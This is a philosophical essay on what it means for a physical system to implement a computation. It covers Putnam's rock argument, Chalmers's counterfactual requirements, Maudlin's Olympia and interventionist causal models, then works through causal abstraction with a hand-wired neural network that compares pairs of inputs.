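# Causal Models and Causal Abstraction as Accounts of Computational Implementation

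## What it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm

Computational implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system carries out. The computation is an abstract procedure for turning some symbols into others, which mathematicians can define and prove theorems about without mentioning any machine. The system is a concrete thing, such as a laptop or perhaps a brain. The problem of computational implementation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls it, is what must hold between the two for the system to carry out the computation. The mathematical theory of computation does not answer this question because it deals with computation in the abstract.

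When someone enters 27 + 5 on a pocket calculator, the display shows 32. An engineer will say that the calculator adds, and may also say that it does so by summing the units, 7 and 5, writing 2, and carrying 1 into the tens. Anyone with a pencil can check the first claim by comparing answers. The second claim is about how the calculator reaches its answers, and it is true only if something in the circuitry is the carry. It is hard to say what makes something the carry, because the circuitry contains only changing voltages and no numbers.

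A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states that a physicist can simulate with a program, but it does not follow that the rock runs the program. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, asks why people readily describe laptops and nervous systems as computing but seldom say the same of stomachs, hurricanes or rocks. Kersten (2026), in a review of Neal G. Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, finds it harder than one might expect to justify the seemingly obvious claim that a laptop computes and a rock does not.

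The answer matters outside philosophy. Shagrir points out that computer scientists would have no reason to look for faster algorithms for problems they can already solve slowly if every object ran every algorithm. Cognitive scientists explain behaviour by the computations that brains perform. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a science that can record and alter any neural activity in the brain. Many cognitive scientists have argued that much work would remain even then, because they want explanations in terms of algorithms, and recordings of neural activity do not by themselves provide them. Researchers who study artificial neural networks are already in that position, since they can read and change every number inside a network and still not know what algorithm it follows.

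### The mapping answer

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the earliest influential answer in the 1960s, now called the "simple mapping account". On this account, a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes the system's physical states to the states of the computation and preserves the transitions between them. Whenever the computation goes from state s1 to state s2, a system in a physical state that maps to s1 must go into one that maps to s2. For the calculator, the mapping might take any voltage above some threshold to 1 and any voltage below it to 0, and groups of wires might then represent digits. The mapping has to lump states together because voltage varies continuously, while the procedure for adding has only separate steps.

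The account is too weak because it requires a fit only with the states the system actually passes through, and it doesn't limit how those states can be paired with the computation's. Putnam himself argued in 1988 that, on these terms, an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a finite number of states), so the account would not distinguish a calculator from a rock.

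Many later accounts therefore require more than a match between a sequence of physical states and a sequence of computational states. Some require the mapping to hold also for what the system would have done in other circumstances. Others, including David Chalmers's, require the physical states to cause one another in the pattern the computation specifies. Accounts of this second kind are clear only if their notion of cause is clear.

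### Causes and interventions

Interventionism is the view that a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed its best-known modern forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the view with a barometer. The barometer's reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both. But if an experimenter moves the needle by hand, independently of the pressure, this doesn't change whether a storm comes, so the barometer does not cause the storm.

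To test whether one variable causes another, a manipulation must influence the second only through the first. Patients given a useless pill may still recover, because being treated can help them independently of the drug. Woodward therefore requires that the intervention alone fix the variable, that it reach the effect only through that variable, that it share no cause with the effect that acts by another path, and that it leave the effect's other causes unchanged. For Pearl, each variable has its own mechanism, and intervening on a variable replaces that mechanism with a chosen value while leaving every other mechanism intact.

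Observing a system is no substitute for intervening on it, because systems with different causal structures can have the same observable behaviour. Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation, simplified here, shows this. In one system, Y copies X, and Z is the sum of X and Y. In a second system, Y copies X, and Z is twice X. The two systems agree for every value of X. If X is 3, for example, Y is 3 and Z is 6 in both. But if someone sets Y to 0 by hand while X stays at 3, Z drops to 3 in the first system and stays at 6 in the second.

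One objection to interventionism is that it is circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of causing. Its defenders accept that they have not reduced causation to something else. They reply that experimenters can learn whether X causes Y from other causal facts, about how they changed X, without already knowing the answer. An account of implementation that builds on interventionism has the same limitation, since it takes the causal facts about the hardware as given and uses them to identify which computation the hardware carries out.

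### A circuit that compares pairs

A causal model represents such facts. In the version Geiger and colleagues use, it consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents.

Their running example is a small circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each of them 0 or 1. Three more variables depend on these:

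- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

So C is 1 when the digits match in both pairs or in neither. The inputs also have mechanisms, which set them to 0 by default, and giving the circuit an input means overriding these mechanisms.

Running the model means computing each variable in turn, starting from the inputs. No variable in the circuit depends on itself, directly or through other variables, so each set of inputs gives exactly one result. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0.

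Setting B2 to 1 by hand is an intervention. It replaces the function that computes B2 with the constant 1, so B2 no longer depends on A3 and A4. Everything else works as before. B1 is still 1, and C, which compares B1 with B2, becomes 1.

| Run | A1, A2 | A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same input, B2 set to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
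| B2 still set to 1, A1 changed to 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First input again, C set to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, B2 has the value for a match even though A3 and A4 differ. No ordinary input could put the circuit in this state, but an intervention can, and it shows what the circuit would have done if B2 had registered a match with nothing else altered. In the last row, B1 and B2 have the same values as in the first, because C is their effect and changing an effect doesn't change its causes, just as moving the barometer's needle doesn't change the air pressure.

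One can also change a mechanism without making it constant, for instance by making B2 equal to 1 only when A3 and A4 are both 1. Geiger and colleagues call any operation that changes a model's mechanisms an "interventional", and ordinary interventions are a special case.

Setting B2 by hand was easy because the circuit's description gives the meaning of its values. A trained neural network comes with no such description, and it may be far from clear which internal number would stand for a match. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using a value from another run. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it with two inputs, a base and a source. The intervention runs the model on the source, records the chosen variable's value, then runs the model on the base with the variable fixed at that value.

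Let the base again be 1, 1, 1, 0, and let the source be 0, 1, 0, 0. In the source, the first pair differs and the second matches, so B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and C is 0. Copying the source's value of B2 into the base run changes C to 1, although both original runs ended in 0. The new output combines the base's result for the first pair with the source's result for the second, so predicting it requires knowing that the circuit keeps the two results separate. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and half of these are less informative because both inputs give B2 the same value and the swap changes nothing.

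### Algorithms as causal models

The circuit could represent hardware, with a wire for each variable, or an algorithm that checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues write out this algorithm with shapes as inputs. Given two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, it returns False because one pair matches and the other does not. If we force the first result to False, the algorithm returns True because the two results now agree.

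Longer procedures can have the same form. Programmers already reason causally when they debug, asking which variable made the output go wrong. *Causal Abstraction* contains a causal model of bubble sort, a method that passes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping them if the left one is larger. The model has a variable for each position in the list on each pass, one for the outcome of each comparison, and one for the value being carried to the right. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the first pass swaps 3 with 1 and then with 2, leaving 1, 2, 3. If someone intervenes to make the first comparison come out false, the method leaves 3 in first place, carries 1 onward, and ends the pass with 3, 1, 2. The second pass then puts the list in order. The intervention changes the intermediate list but not the final answer, which we could not learn from bubble sort's outputs alone.

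For a Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, the variables can be the cells of the tape. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) defines an intervention on such a machine as fixing certain cells at the outset and ignoring all later attempts to write to them. This can have a different effect from an intervention on a set of equations. In one of the paper's examples, Bea and Cam would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already on the way. Each looks once, sees nobody and sets off, so both help. If "Bea is helping" is instead held at true from the start, Cam sees Bea and stays at home, even though Bea would have ended up helping anyway. In a causal model like the circuit, holding a variable at the value it would have had changes nothing.

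The discrepancy disappears if the model has separate variables for Bea's helping at the start and at the end, just as the bubble-sort model has separate variables for each pass. Ibeling and Icard think this is too strict to require of every model, since the order of events inside a program may be unknown. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) describes a class of programs that avoid the discrepancy because they behave as causal models do under every intervention. Among other requirements, these programs must reach a result whichever variables one holds fixed.

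One proposal describes the physical system with a detailed causal model, the low-level model, and the algorithm with a coarser one, the high-level model. On this proposal, the system implements the algorithm if, under a suitable mapping between the models, intervening on the system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then applying it to the algorithm. Causal abstraction is the general name for relations of this kind. In a calculator, for example, part of the circuitry is the carry if changing only that part alters the displayed sum as the addition algorithm predicts.

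Geiger and colleagues, who defend a version of this proposal, state that it relates one model to another. A claim about a calculator or a brain therefore depends on choosing the right variables to describe it. The mapping must also be "suitable", because the simple account made mappings too easy to find. Some philosophers would accept the proposal as an account of implementation but deny that it explains computing. Shagrir holds that rocks, stomachs and hurricanes implement formal structures of some sort but do not compute, because their states do not represent anything.

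Ten cases test the proposal, and the first is Putnam's rock.

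## Putnam's rock: which counterfactuals a computing system must satisfy

Putnam's argument about the rock, published in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, begins with automata that receive no input. Such a machine has a set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. Suppose it has two states, A and B, and each leads to the other. Starting from A, it runs through A, B, A, B.

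Suppose a rock lies in the sun from 12:00 to 12:04. Let s1 be the set of exact physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s4. Define a as "s1 or s3" and b as "s2 or s4". Over the four minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b. If a stands for A and b for B, every change in the machine has a matching change in the rock, which is all the simple mapping account requires.

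The mapping always succeeds because the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam assumed this of ordinary objects, since radiation from their surroundings keeps altering them. Each minute therefore brings a new state, which we can label with whichever machine state comes next. A conflict could arise only if a state recurred. If the rock went through s1, s2, s1 while the machine went through A, B, C, then s1 would have to stand for both A and C. Because the rock's states don't repeat, we can also map the same four minutes onto a machine that runs A, B, C, A by letting A be "s1 or s4", B be s2 and C be s3. For a longer computation, we divide the time into shorter intervals.

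Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, thinks the fault in Putnam's argument lies in the transitions. He does not rely on the objection that "s1 or s3" is not a real state of the rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection. The mapping for the calculator also groups many different voltages together.

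### Transitions that did not happen

Every time the rock was in a during those four minutes, it was next in b. Chalmers argues that a computing system must also be one that would go to b if it were in a, however it got into a. He calls a statement of this kind a strong conditional and compares it with a law of nature. If bodies attracted one another only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that a law of gravity.

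The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and with slightly different weather it might have gone from a to some state that is neither a nor b. Putnam argued that a does cause b, since an all-knowing observer could deduce the later state from the earlier one, the laws of nature and the outside influences on the rock. But as Chalmers points out, the observer would also need to know the influences during the next minute. Being able to predict the next state with that information does not show that the earlier state is enough to bring it about.

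The second failure concerns states that the machine never enters on this run. Suppose the rule also takes C to D and D to C. A machine that starts in A will never reach C, but the transition from C to D is still part of the machine's definition. Putnam's mapping pairs no state of the rock with C, and if we pick an unused state to stand for C, nothing ensures that it would lead to a state that stands for D. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to cover every state of the machine, and the physical system to reproduce every transition in its table. The rock reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states on one run. A film of a calculator working out 27 + 5 also reproduces only a trace, because it shows 32 whatever keys the viewer presses.

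The demand for reliability does not depend on the rest of his theory. *Computational Implementation* (2016) rejects his general approach, but its summary still requires a system to move reliably between computational states according to the model's instructions. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, likewise require the match to hold across the inputs and perturbations for which the computation is defined, in order to exclude mappings read off a single recorded run afterwards.

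### Two readings of "if it had been in state A"

Counterfactuals are statements about what would have happened if something had been different, and philosophers disagree about what makes them true. On David Lewis's analysis from the 1970s, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true when Y happens in the possible worlds that include X and otherwise most resemble ours. On the interventionist reading, it is true when Y follows if we set X from outside and leave its usual causes as they were.

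The readings can differ because X normally has causes. If the barometer's needle had stood lower, the most similar world might be one in which the air pressure was lower too, and then a storm would have followed. But moving the needle by hand brings no storm. To exclude this kind of backtracking, Lewis proposed a standard of similarity that keeps the past fixed until shortly before the change and then allows a small breach of the laws of nature. With that standard his reading usually agrees with the interventionist one, but the agreement depends on the choice of standard. Putnam used this against his critics, replying that similarity between possible worlds is even vaguer than the notion they wanted to explain.

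To apply both readings to the rock, suppose that only its temperature matters. It is 20 degrees at 12:00, 22 at 12:01 and 24 at 12:02. Then a cloud covers the sun for a minute, and the rock cools to 23 by 12:03. State a is "20 or 24", and state b is "22 or 23". The rock was in b at 12:01. If it had been in a instead, would it have been in b at 12:02, as the machine requires?

If we let the past vary, we can imagine a world where everything, including the cloud, happened a minute earlier. There the rock is at 24 degrees at 12:01 and 23 at 12:02, so a leads to b and the conditional is true. But it is true only because we moved the cloud along with the rock, and Lewis's stricter standard would keep the cloud at its original time.

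On the interventionist reading, someone heats the rock to 24 degrees at 12:01 without changing the sunlight. By 12:02 the sun has warmed it to about 26 degrees, which the mapping doesn't assign to any state. If someone instead puts the rock into state a by cooling it to 20 degrees, it warms to 22 and is in b, as it should be. The mapping treats both 20 and 24 degrees as a, but only 20 leads to b, so the rock doesn't implement the machine.

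The interventionist reading thus replaces a judgment about which worlds are most similar with an operation on the rock. The strong conditionals that Chalmers requires are close to this, since they cover all, or perhaps most, situations where the system is in state a, however unlike the actual one. But they also cover changes in the system's surroundings. Heating the rock doesn't change the weather, so testing whether a transition would survive a change of weather requires intervening on the weather too. Neither reading settles how many such changes a computer must withstand. A laptop in a furnace stops computing, for example, and Chalmers leaves open whether to set aside such extraordinary conditions.

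### Clocks, dials and records of the input

Some rocks will pass the interventionist test. Chalmers shows this himself, with a system that contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with many possible states that stays in whichever one it is put in. He thinks most physical systems probably contain both, since radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on a rock's surface as the dial.

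In the machine where A alternates with B and C alternates with D, we label the combinations of clock and dial as follows.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

Suppose someone sets the dial to 2 and the clock to 3, which puts the system in a state that stands for C. At the next tick the clock moves to 4, the dial stays at 2, and the system is in a state that stands for D. Every other combination works the same way, provided the clock never runs out, because otherwise the states in the last column have no successor. The system satisfies all the machine's conditionals under intervention, including those for states it would never have entered by itself. With enough dial positions, the same method works for every automaton without input.

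Chalmers attributes this result to the simplicity of the automaton. An automaton without input can only follow a single path until it starts to cycle, or at best one of several such paths, and a clock with a dial has that much structure. He accepts that nearly everything implements some very simple automaton, but denies that such a simple automaton could describe a mind.

When an automaton takes input, its next state depends on both its present state and the input. A clock goes through the same states whatever the input, so it fails as soon as two inputs should lead to different states. But a system that records its inputs can still pass. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* uses an example from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a vending machine that accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells a Coke for 15 cents. Its three states are holding nothing, holding 5 cents and holding 10 cents. Suppose a device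 only lists the coins it has received. We label the lists "10" and "5, 5" as holding 10 cents, the list "5, 10" as holding nothing, and so on. Whatever list we write into the device by hand, the next coin produces a longer list with the right label. As long as the device also gives the right drinks and change, it implements the automaton on this definition, even if no part of it keeps a running total.

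Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 whatever the input with one that works out at length whether the input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to a system that implements the first machine, it also implements the second. In his own version of this argument, Putnam had claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. He concluded that, if so, the theory that mental states consist in functional organisation reduces to the theory that they consist in dispositions to behave.

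Schiller proposes that two physical states may count as the same computational state only if we could swap one for the other without disturbing the system's pattern of behaviour. A real vending machine passes, since it makes no difference whether it holds one 10-cent coin or two 5-cent coins. Godfrey-Smith described a bucket of water that imitates the machine. Each coin leaves the water in a new state, and a device translates the ripples into drinks and change. Schiller argues that a swap would change the ripples, so someone would have to rework the translation. But the device might need no reworking if it already had an entry for every ripple that each state of the water can produce, so it is unclear how much the constraint excludes.

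Chalmers's preferred remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, a machine whose overall state has separate parts. Each part has its own rule, which may depend on the other parts and on the input, and each must correspond to its own region of the physical system. The circuit that compares pairs has such parts, since we could set B2 without changing B1. A record of inputs is no longer enough, because we can put two regions into states from different histories and the system must still continue correctly. It could do so if every region stored the whole previous state of the system, but a system with three parts would then triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that such a system is logically possible and that his definition wrongly admits it, but he suggests that a further condition on causal structure might exclude it.

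Interventions do not determine how we may group physical states. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* reports an argument by Matthias Scheutz that Putnam's theorem may return if nothing restricts the grouping, even when the state-transition conditionals support counterfactuals. The same freedom underlies a theorem that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex. Kanai and Ma respond by distinguishing implementation from what they call intrinsic realization. An observer might code a system's states so that the transitions come out right for all relevant inputs, but intrinsic realization also requires each group of states to make a difference to how the system behaves when disturbed.

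Others think we can accept the result. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that claims about implementation need not be trivial even if every physical system implements every computation. On this view, we ascribe a computation to a system relative to a way of regarding it that the context makes salient. This might preserve scientists' use of such claims, but it gives up the idea that physical facts alone separate the laptop from the rock.

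### Machinery that does nothing

Some critics think the counterfactual requirement is too strong. They ask how transitions that never occur can matter to what a system is doing now. The objection is strongest when applied to conscious experience, and both of its best-known versions attack the view that running the right program is enough for it.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, begins with a machine of Alan Turing's, a wheel with three positions that advances one position each second unless a brake is on. If the brake's position is left unspecified, each state has two possible successors. If the brake stays off, the wheel goes through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Fixing the input in this way turns a branching machine into one without input, so a counter can match the sequence by Putnam's method, with the counts 1 and 4 standing for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3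 and 6 for the third.

He then imagines two robots that look steadily at a red square. The first, R1, runs a rich program and, we suppose, experiences red. The second, R2, goes through the same series of computational states, but only by a mapping of Putnam's kind onto some open physical system. We now change R1 into a copy of R2 step by step, each time deleting a branch of the program that the robot never enters while the square stays red. If R1 experiences red and R2 does not, the experience must fade or vanish at some step, although the robot never used the deleted branches. Bishop finds this implausible and infers that the two robots have the same experience. In that case any open physical system, including a rock, would have it too, and he takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

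Chalmers objected that R2, like a clockwork toy, is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop answers that R1 could lose its sensitivity too. Damage to the link between its camera and its image memory might leave a red square permanently in the memory. The program would keep running as before, and the robot would presumably still experience red, much as a person does in a hallucination.

Interventions separate these two cases. In the damaged R1, the memory no longer depends on the camera, but the rest of the program still depends on the memory. If someone writes a blue square into the memory by hand, R1 reports blue. In R2 nothing depends on the memory, so the same operation changes nothing. The damaged R1 therefore still runs its program on a constant input, and R2 does not. This is a good answer to the question of which robot implements the program, but Bishop could accept it and still ask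 why an experience should depend on the result of an operation that nobody performs.

The other version, in Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), is more elaborate. It describes a machine called Klara that runs a program on a tape made of a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for the other. For one particular tape and a limited number of steps, an engineer can rearrange the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. Where Klara returns to an earlier trough, the engineer adds a second trough to the row and connects the two with a pipe. A simple arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs according to a fixed plan, will then change this tape exactly as Klara would.

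The arm does not respond to the water, so it would go wrong on any other tape. Maudlin therefore puts a float in each trough and chains each float to a copy of Klara. A wooden block between the gears holds each copy in the state that the program would have reached at that trough. If the water level differs from the expected one, the float moves and pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops. He calls the whole assembly Olympia. It works correctly on every tape, but on the expected tape no float moves and the copies of Klara stand still throughout.

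Suppose that running the program on this tape is enough for a toothache, and that no system can have one without performing some nontrivial computation. Then Olympia has a toothache and the arm alone doesn't, even though their physical activity on the expected tape is the same. Maudlin thinks it nearly inescapable that experience at a given time depends only on physical activity at that time, which contradicts the two assumptions together. In one of his variations, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of every copy of Klara, touching nothing. The copies could no longer start if a float released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should stop. In another, the chains slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled them.

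Maudlin uses a pinball table to argue against the reply that a difference in what would happen is itself a difference in physical activity. If some pins far from the ball's path are removed, the ball takes the same course as before and a physicist would explain it in the same way, although a ball that started elsewhere would now behave differently.

Maudlin's Olympia argument does not depend on Putnam's theorem. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) points out that Maudlin presupposes that suitable restrictions on counterfactuals are enough to block the theorem, so his argument is aimed at accounts like Chalmers's. On the interventionist reading, the intact Olympia seems to implement the program, since if we empty a trough that should be full, a copy of Klara continues as the program prescribes. The jammed Olympia does not. Requiring separate parts for the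 machine's state and its place on the tape would exclude both versions as described, because the position of the arm stands for both and we cannot change one without the other. But an engineer could add a pointer for the machine's state, with its own chains to further copies of Klara, so the requirement would only make the argument more cumbersome.

*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) makes a more promising reply, that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of the computational activity, which Olympia's input is not. If we hold all the copies of Klara frozen and then change the water, the arm does what it did before, so the water affects the result only through machinery that was idle on the original run. In Klara itself, the water affects the result through the mechanism that is working. Testing this requirement therefore takes interventions on two things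 at once, and the requirement excludes Olympia without banning idle parts. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects instead that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations.

In 2008 the philosopher Colin Klein instead gave up part of the counterfactual requirement. On his dispositional account, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A system then doesn't need structure that plays no part in the run, and it can implement a program running on some inputs but not on others. Jamming the idle copies of Klara would therefore not by itself stop a computation on the expected tape, but would only reduce the range of tapes the system can handle.

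This removes the mystery of the untouched piece of metal, and it fits ordinary talk about machines, since we say that a calculator with a broken 9 key can still add 27 and 5. But Klein still has to explain why the arm by itself is not running the program on the expected tape, given that it makes all the right changes. Part of the answer must be that the arm's movements do not depend on the water, which is a claim about what would happen if the water were different. Klein's proposal therefore limits which counterfactuals matter but still needs some of them. Anyone who claims that a system implements a program has to specify the inputs and interventions for which the match holds. If only the actual input is considered and no interventions are allowed, Putnam's rock again counts as implementing the program.

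## A small neural network wired by hand: the definition of causal abstraction

The definition of causal abstraction specifies the inputs and interventions for which the match must hold. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a neural network small enough to run with pencil and paper. They chose its weights to make it carry out the algorithm of the circuit that compares pairs.

A neural network is a causal model whose variables, called units, hold numbers. This one has four inputs (X1 to X4), two hidden layers (H1 to H4 and K1 to K4), and an output (Y). Each unit after the inputs computes a weighted sum of units in the previous layer, using fixed weights, and then applies ReLU, max(0, n), which replaces a negative sum with 0.

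- H1 = max(0, X1 − X2) and H2 = max(0, X2 − X1)
- H3 = max(0, X3 − X4) and H4 = max(0, X4 − X3)
- K1 = max(0, H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and K2 = max(0, H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- K3 = max(0, H1 + H2) and K4 = max(0, H3 + H4)
- Y = max(0, K1 + K2 − 0.99 K3 − 0.99 K4)

H1 and H2 are both 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. H3 and H4 work the same way for the second pair. Let P be H1 + H2 and Q be H3 + H4, which are each 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Then Y is |P − Q| − 0.99(P + Q), or 0 if that is negative. Y = 0 stands for C = 1 in the circuit, and a positive Y stands for C = 0.

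| Input | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | K1, K2, K3, K4 | Y | Translated: B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The translated values match the circuit's values on the same inputs. The other thirteen inputs also agree, because Y depends only on P and Q. The table omits one combination, a mismatch in the first pair only, which gives 0.01, the same as the mismatch in the second pair only in the first row.

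The minus signs before 0.99 are essential. One circulating text of the paper prints the last two weights as 0.99, but the input 1, 0, 1, 0 would then give 1.98 instead of 0. The network simplifies a larger one in *Causal Abstraction*, where Geiger and colleagues include the minus signs in the output formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, the two weights could be 0, since |P − Q| already gives the answer. The larger network needs nonzero weights because it represents each shape by a pair of arbitrary numbers, so two pairs of shapes can both differ but by different amounts. If P were 2 and Q were 5, |P − Q| would be 3, which would wrongly mean that only one pair differs. Subtracting 0.99 × 7 makes the sum negative and the output 0.

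### Intervening and then translating

Let L be the network, the low-level model, and H the circuit, the high-level model. An exact transformation consists of two maps. The first, τ, takes states of L to states of H, where a state gives a value to every variable. The second, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. If Run(L, i) is the state that L reaches under the intervention i, the two maps form an exact transformation when every i that ω covers satisfies

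τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the circuit under it. For example, let i give the network the input 1, 1, 1, 0 and set H3 and H4 to 0. All four units in the first hidden layer are then 0, so Y is 0 and the translated state has B1, B2 and C all equal to 1. The matching intervention on the circuit sets B2 to 1 on the same input, and we saw earlier that B1, B2 and C are all 1 under that intervention too.

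The maps may leave out some states of L and some interventions on it, but they must cover every state of H and every intervention being considered on H. Otherwise, one could avoid testing a difficult intervention on H by giving it no counterpart in L. If one intervention on L includes another, the translation of the first must include the translation of the second.

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017 to say when two models with different variables can both be correct about the same situation. They required only that some suitable ω exist for a given τ, whereas Geiger and colleagues evaluate a particular pair of maps. Geiger and colleagues also apply the idea to implementation, which neither Rubenstein's paper nor later work on causal abstraction had dealt with explicitly.

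The equation by itself rules out very little. If the only permitted intervention is the empty one, which changes nothing, even Putnam's rock satisfies it. If we permit interventions on inputs alone, and the algorithm's model contains just inputs and outputs, the equation amounts to input-output equivalence. It tests how a system reaches its answers only if we also permit interventions on the variables between input and output.

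### A separate group of units for each variable

Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a map from the group's values to the variable's values. The abstraction ignores any low-level variables outside these groups. The groups and maps determine both τ and ω, since setting a whole group to some values counts as setting its high-level variable to the value they map to. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the resulting pair is an exact transformation.

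In the hand-built network, each input unit corresponds to one input of the circuit, H1 and H2 together correspond to B1, H3 and H4 to B2, and Y to C. No part of the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer. The map covers only interventions on whole groups, so changing H1 alone is not an intervention on B1.

To check the equation, we can leave each input alone or set it to 0 or 1, and leave each pair of hidden units alone or set it to one of the three combinations that inputs produce, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This gives 1,296 interventions on the network, which correspond to 729 on the circuit. We don't need to try them all, because P and Q are always 0 or 1 and the output depends only on them.

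Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern explicitly defined constructive abstraction in 2019, though the idea of grouping variables goes back at least to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. Beckers and Halpern also gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive. Constructive abstraction imposes a requirement similar to Chalmers's, that each part of a computation's state have its own region of the physical system.

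Geiger and colleagues prove that every such assignment amounts to three steps, which take the network to the circuit. The first drops the second hidden layer, so that Y depends directly on H1 to H4. The second merges H1 with H2, and H3 with H4, leaving two variables that each hold a pair of numbers. The third treats "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" as the same value, a mismatch, and merges all positive outputs into one value. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at anything red shows why merging values can improve an explanation. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, it doesn't matter to the comparison which of the two unequal digits was larger.

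The steps can also turn an algorithm into a coarser one. If we drop the comparisons and the carried values from the model of bubble sort, we keep only the list after each pass. If we then merge the passes and keep only the final order, the model links each unsorted list directly to its sorted version. A system that implements bubble sort also implements these coarser models, and any correct sorting method implements the last one. The question of which algorithm a system runs can therefore have several true answers at different levels of detail.

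### States that no input produces

Under the paper's stated rule, B1 is 1 if H1 equals H2 and 0 otherwise. If we set both units to 1 by hand and give the network a matching second pair, both pairs match under this rule, so the circuit gives C = 1. But P is now 2 and Q is 0, so Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which stands for C = 0.

No input could have produced this state, because X1 − X2 and X2 − X1 cannot both be positive. The map for B1 must therefore be partial, assigning values only to the combinations that inputs produce. A rule that sets B1 to 1 only when both units are 0 would handle this state but fail elsewhere. If we set H1 to 0.001 and H2 to 0 and give the network a mismatched second pair, the rule counts both pairs as different, so the circuit gives C = 1. The network's output is about 0.008, which stands for C = 0.

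Geiger and colleagues have a general recipe for constructing partial maps. We run both models on every input and map each group's values to the value its high-level variable has on the same input. Combinations of values that never occur in these runs stay unassigned. If two inputs give a group the same values but give the algorithm's variable different ones, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that grouping. The recipe covers every interchange intervention, since the values copied in one come from an actual run. The resulting claim of implementation concerns only states that the network can reach in this way and doesn't constrain what the network does in other states.

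### Describing the same network with other variables

A group of units can represent a variable only if the system stores that variable separately from the others, and many networks don't. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example of a network that has two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two middle units hold the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. To two decimals, the first unit is 0.94 X1 + 0.34 X2 and the second is −0.34 X1 + 0.94 X2. The output unit adds 1.28 times the first to 0.60 times the second, which recovers X1 + X2, and outputs 1 if the sum is 2.

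Suppose we guess that the first middle unit holds X1. Its value is 1.28 on the input 1, 1 and 0.94 on the input 1, 0. If we copy the 0.94 into a run on 1, 1, the total falls from 2 to about 1.56 and the output changes to 0. But X1 is 1 on both inputs, so if the unit held only X1, copying its value would not have changed the output.

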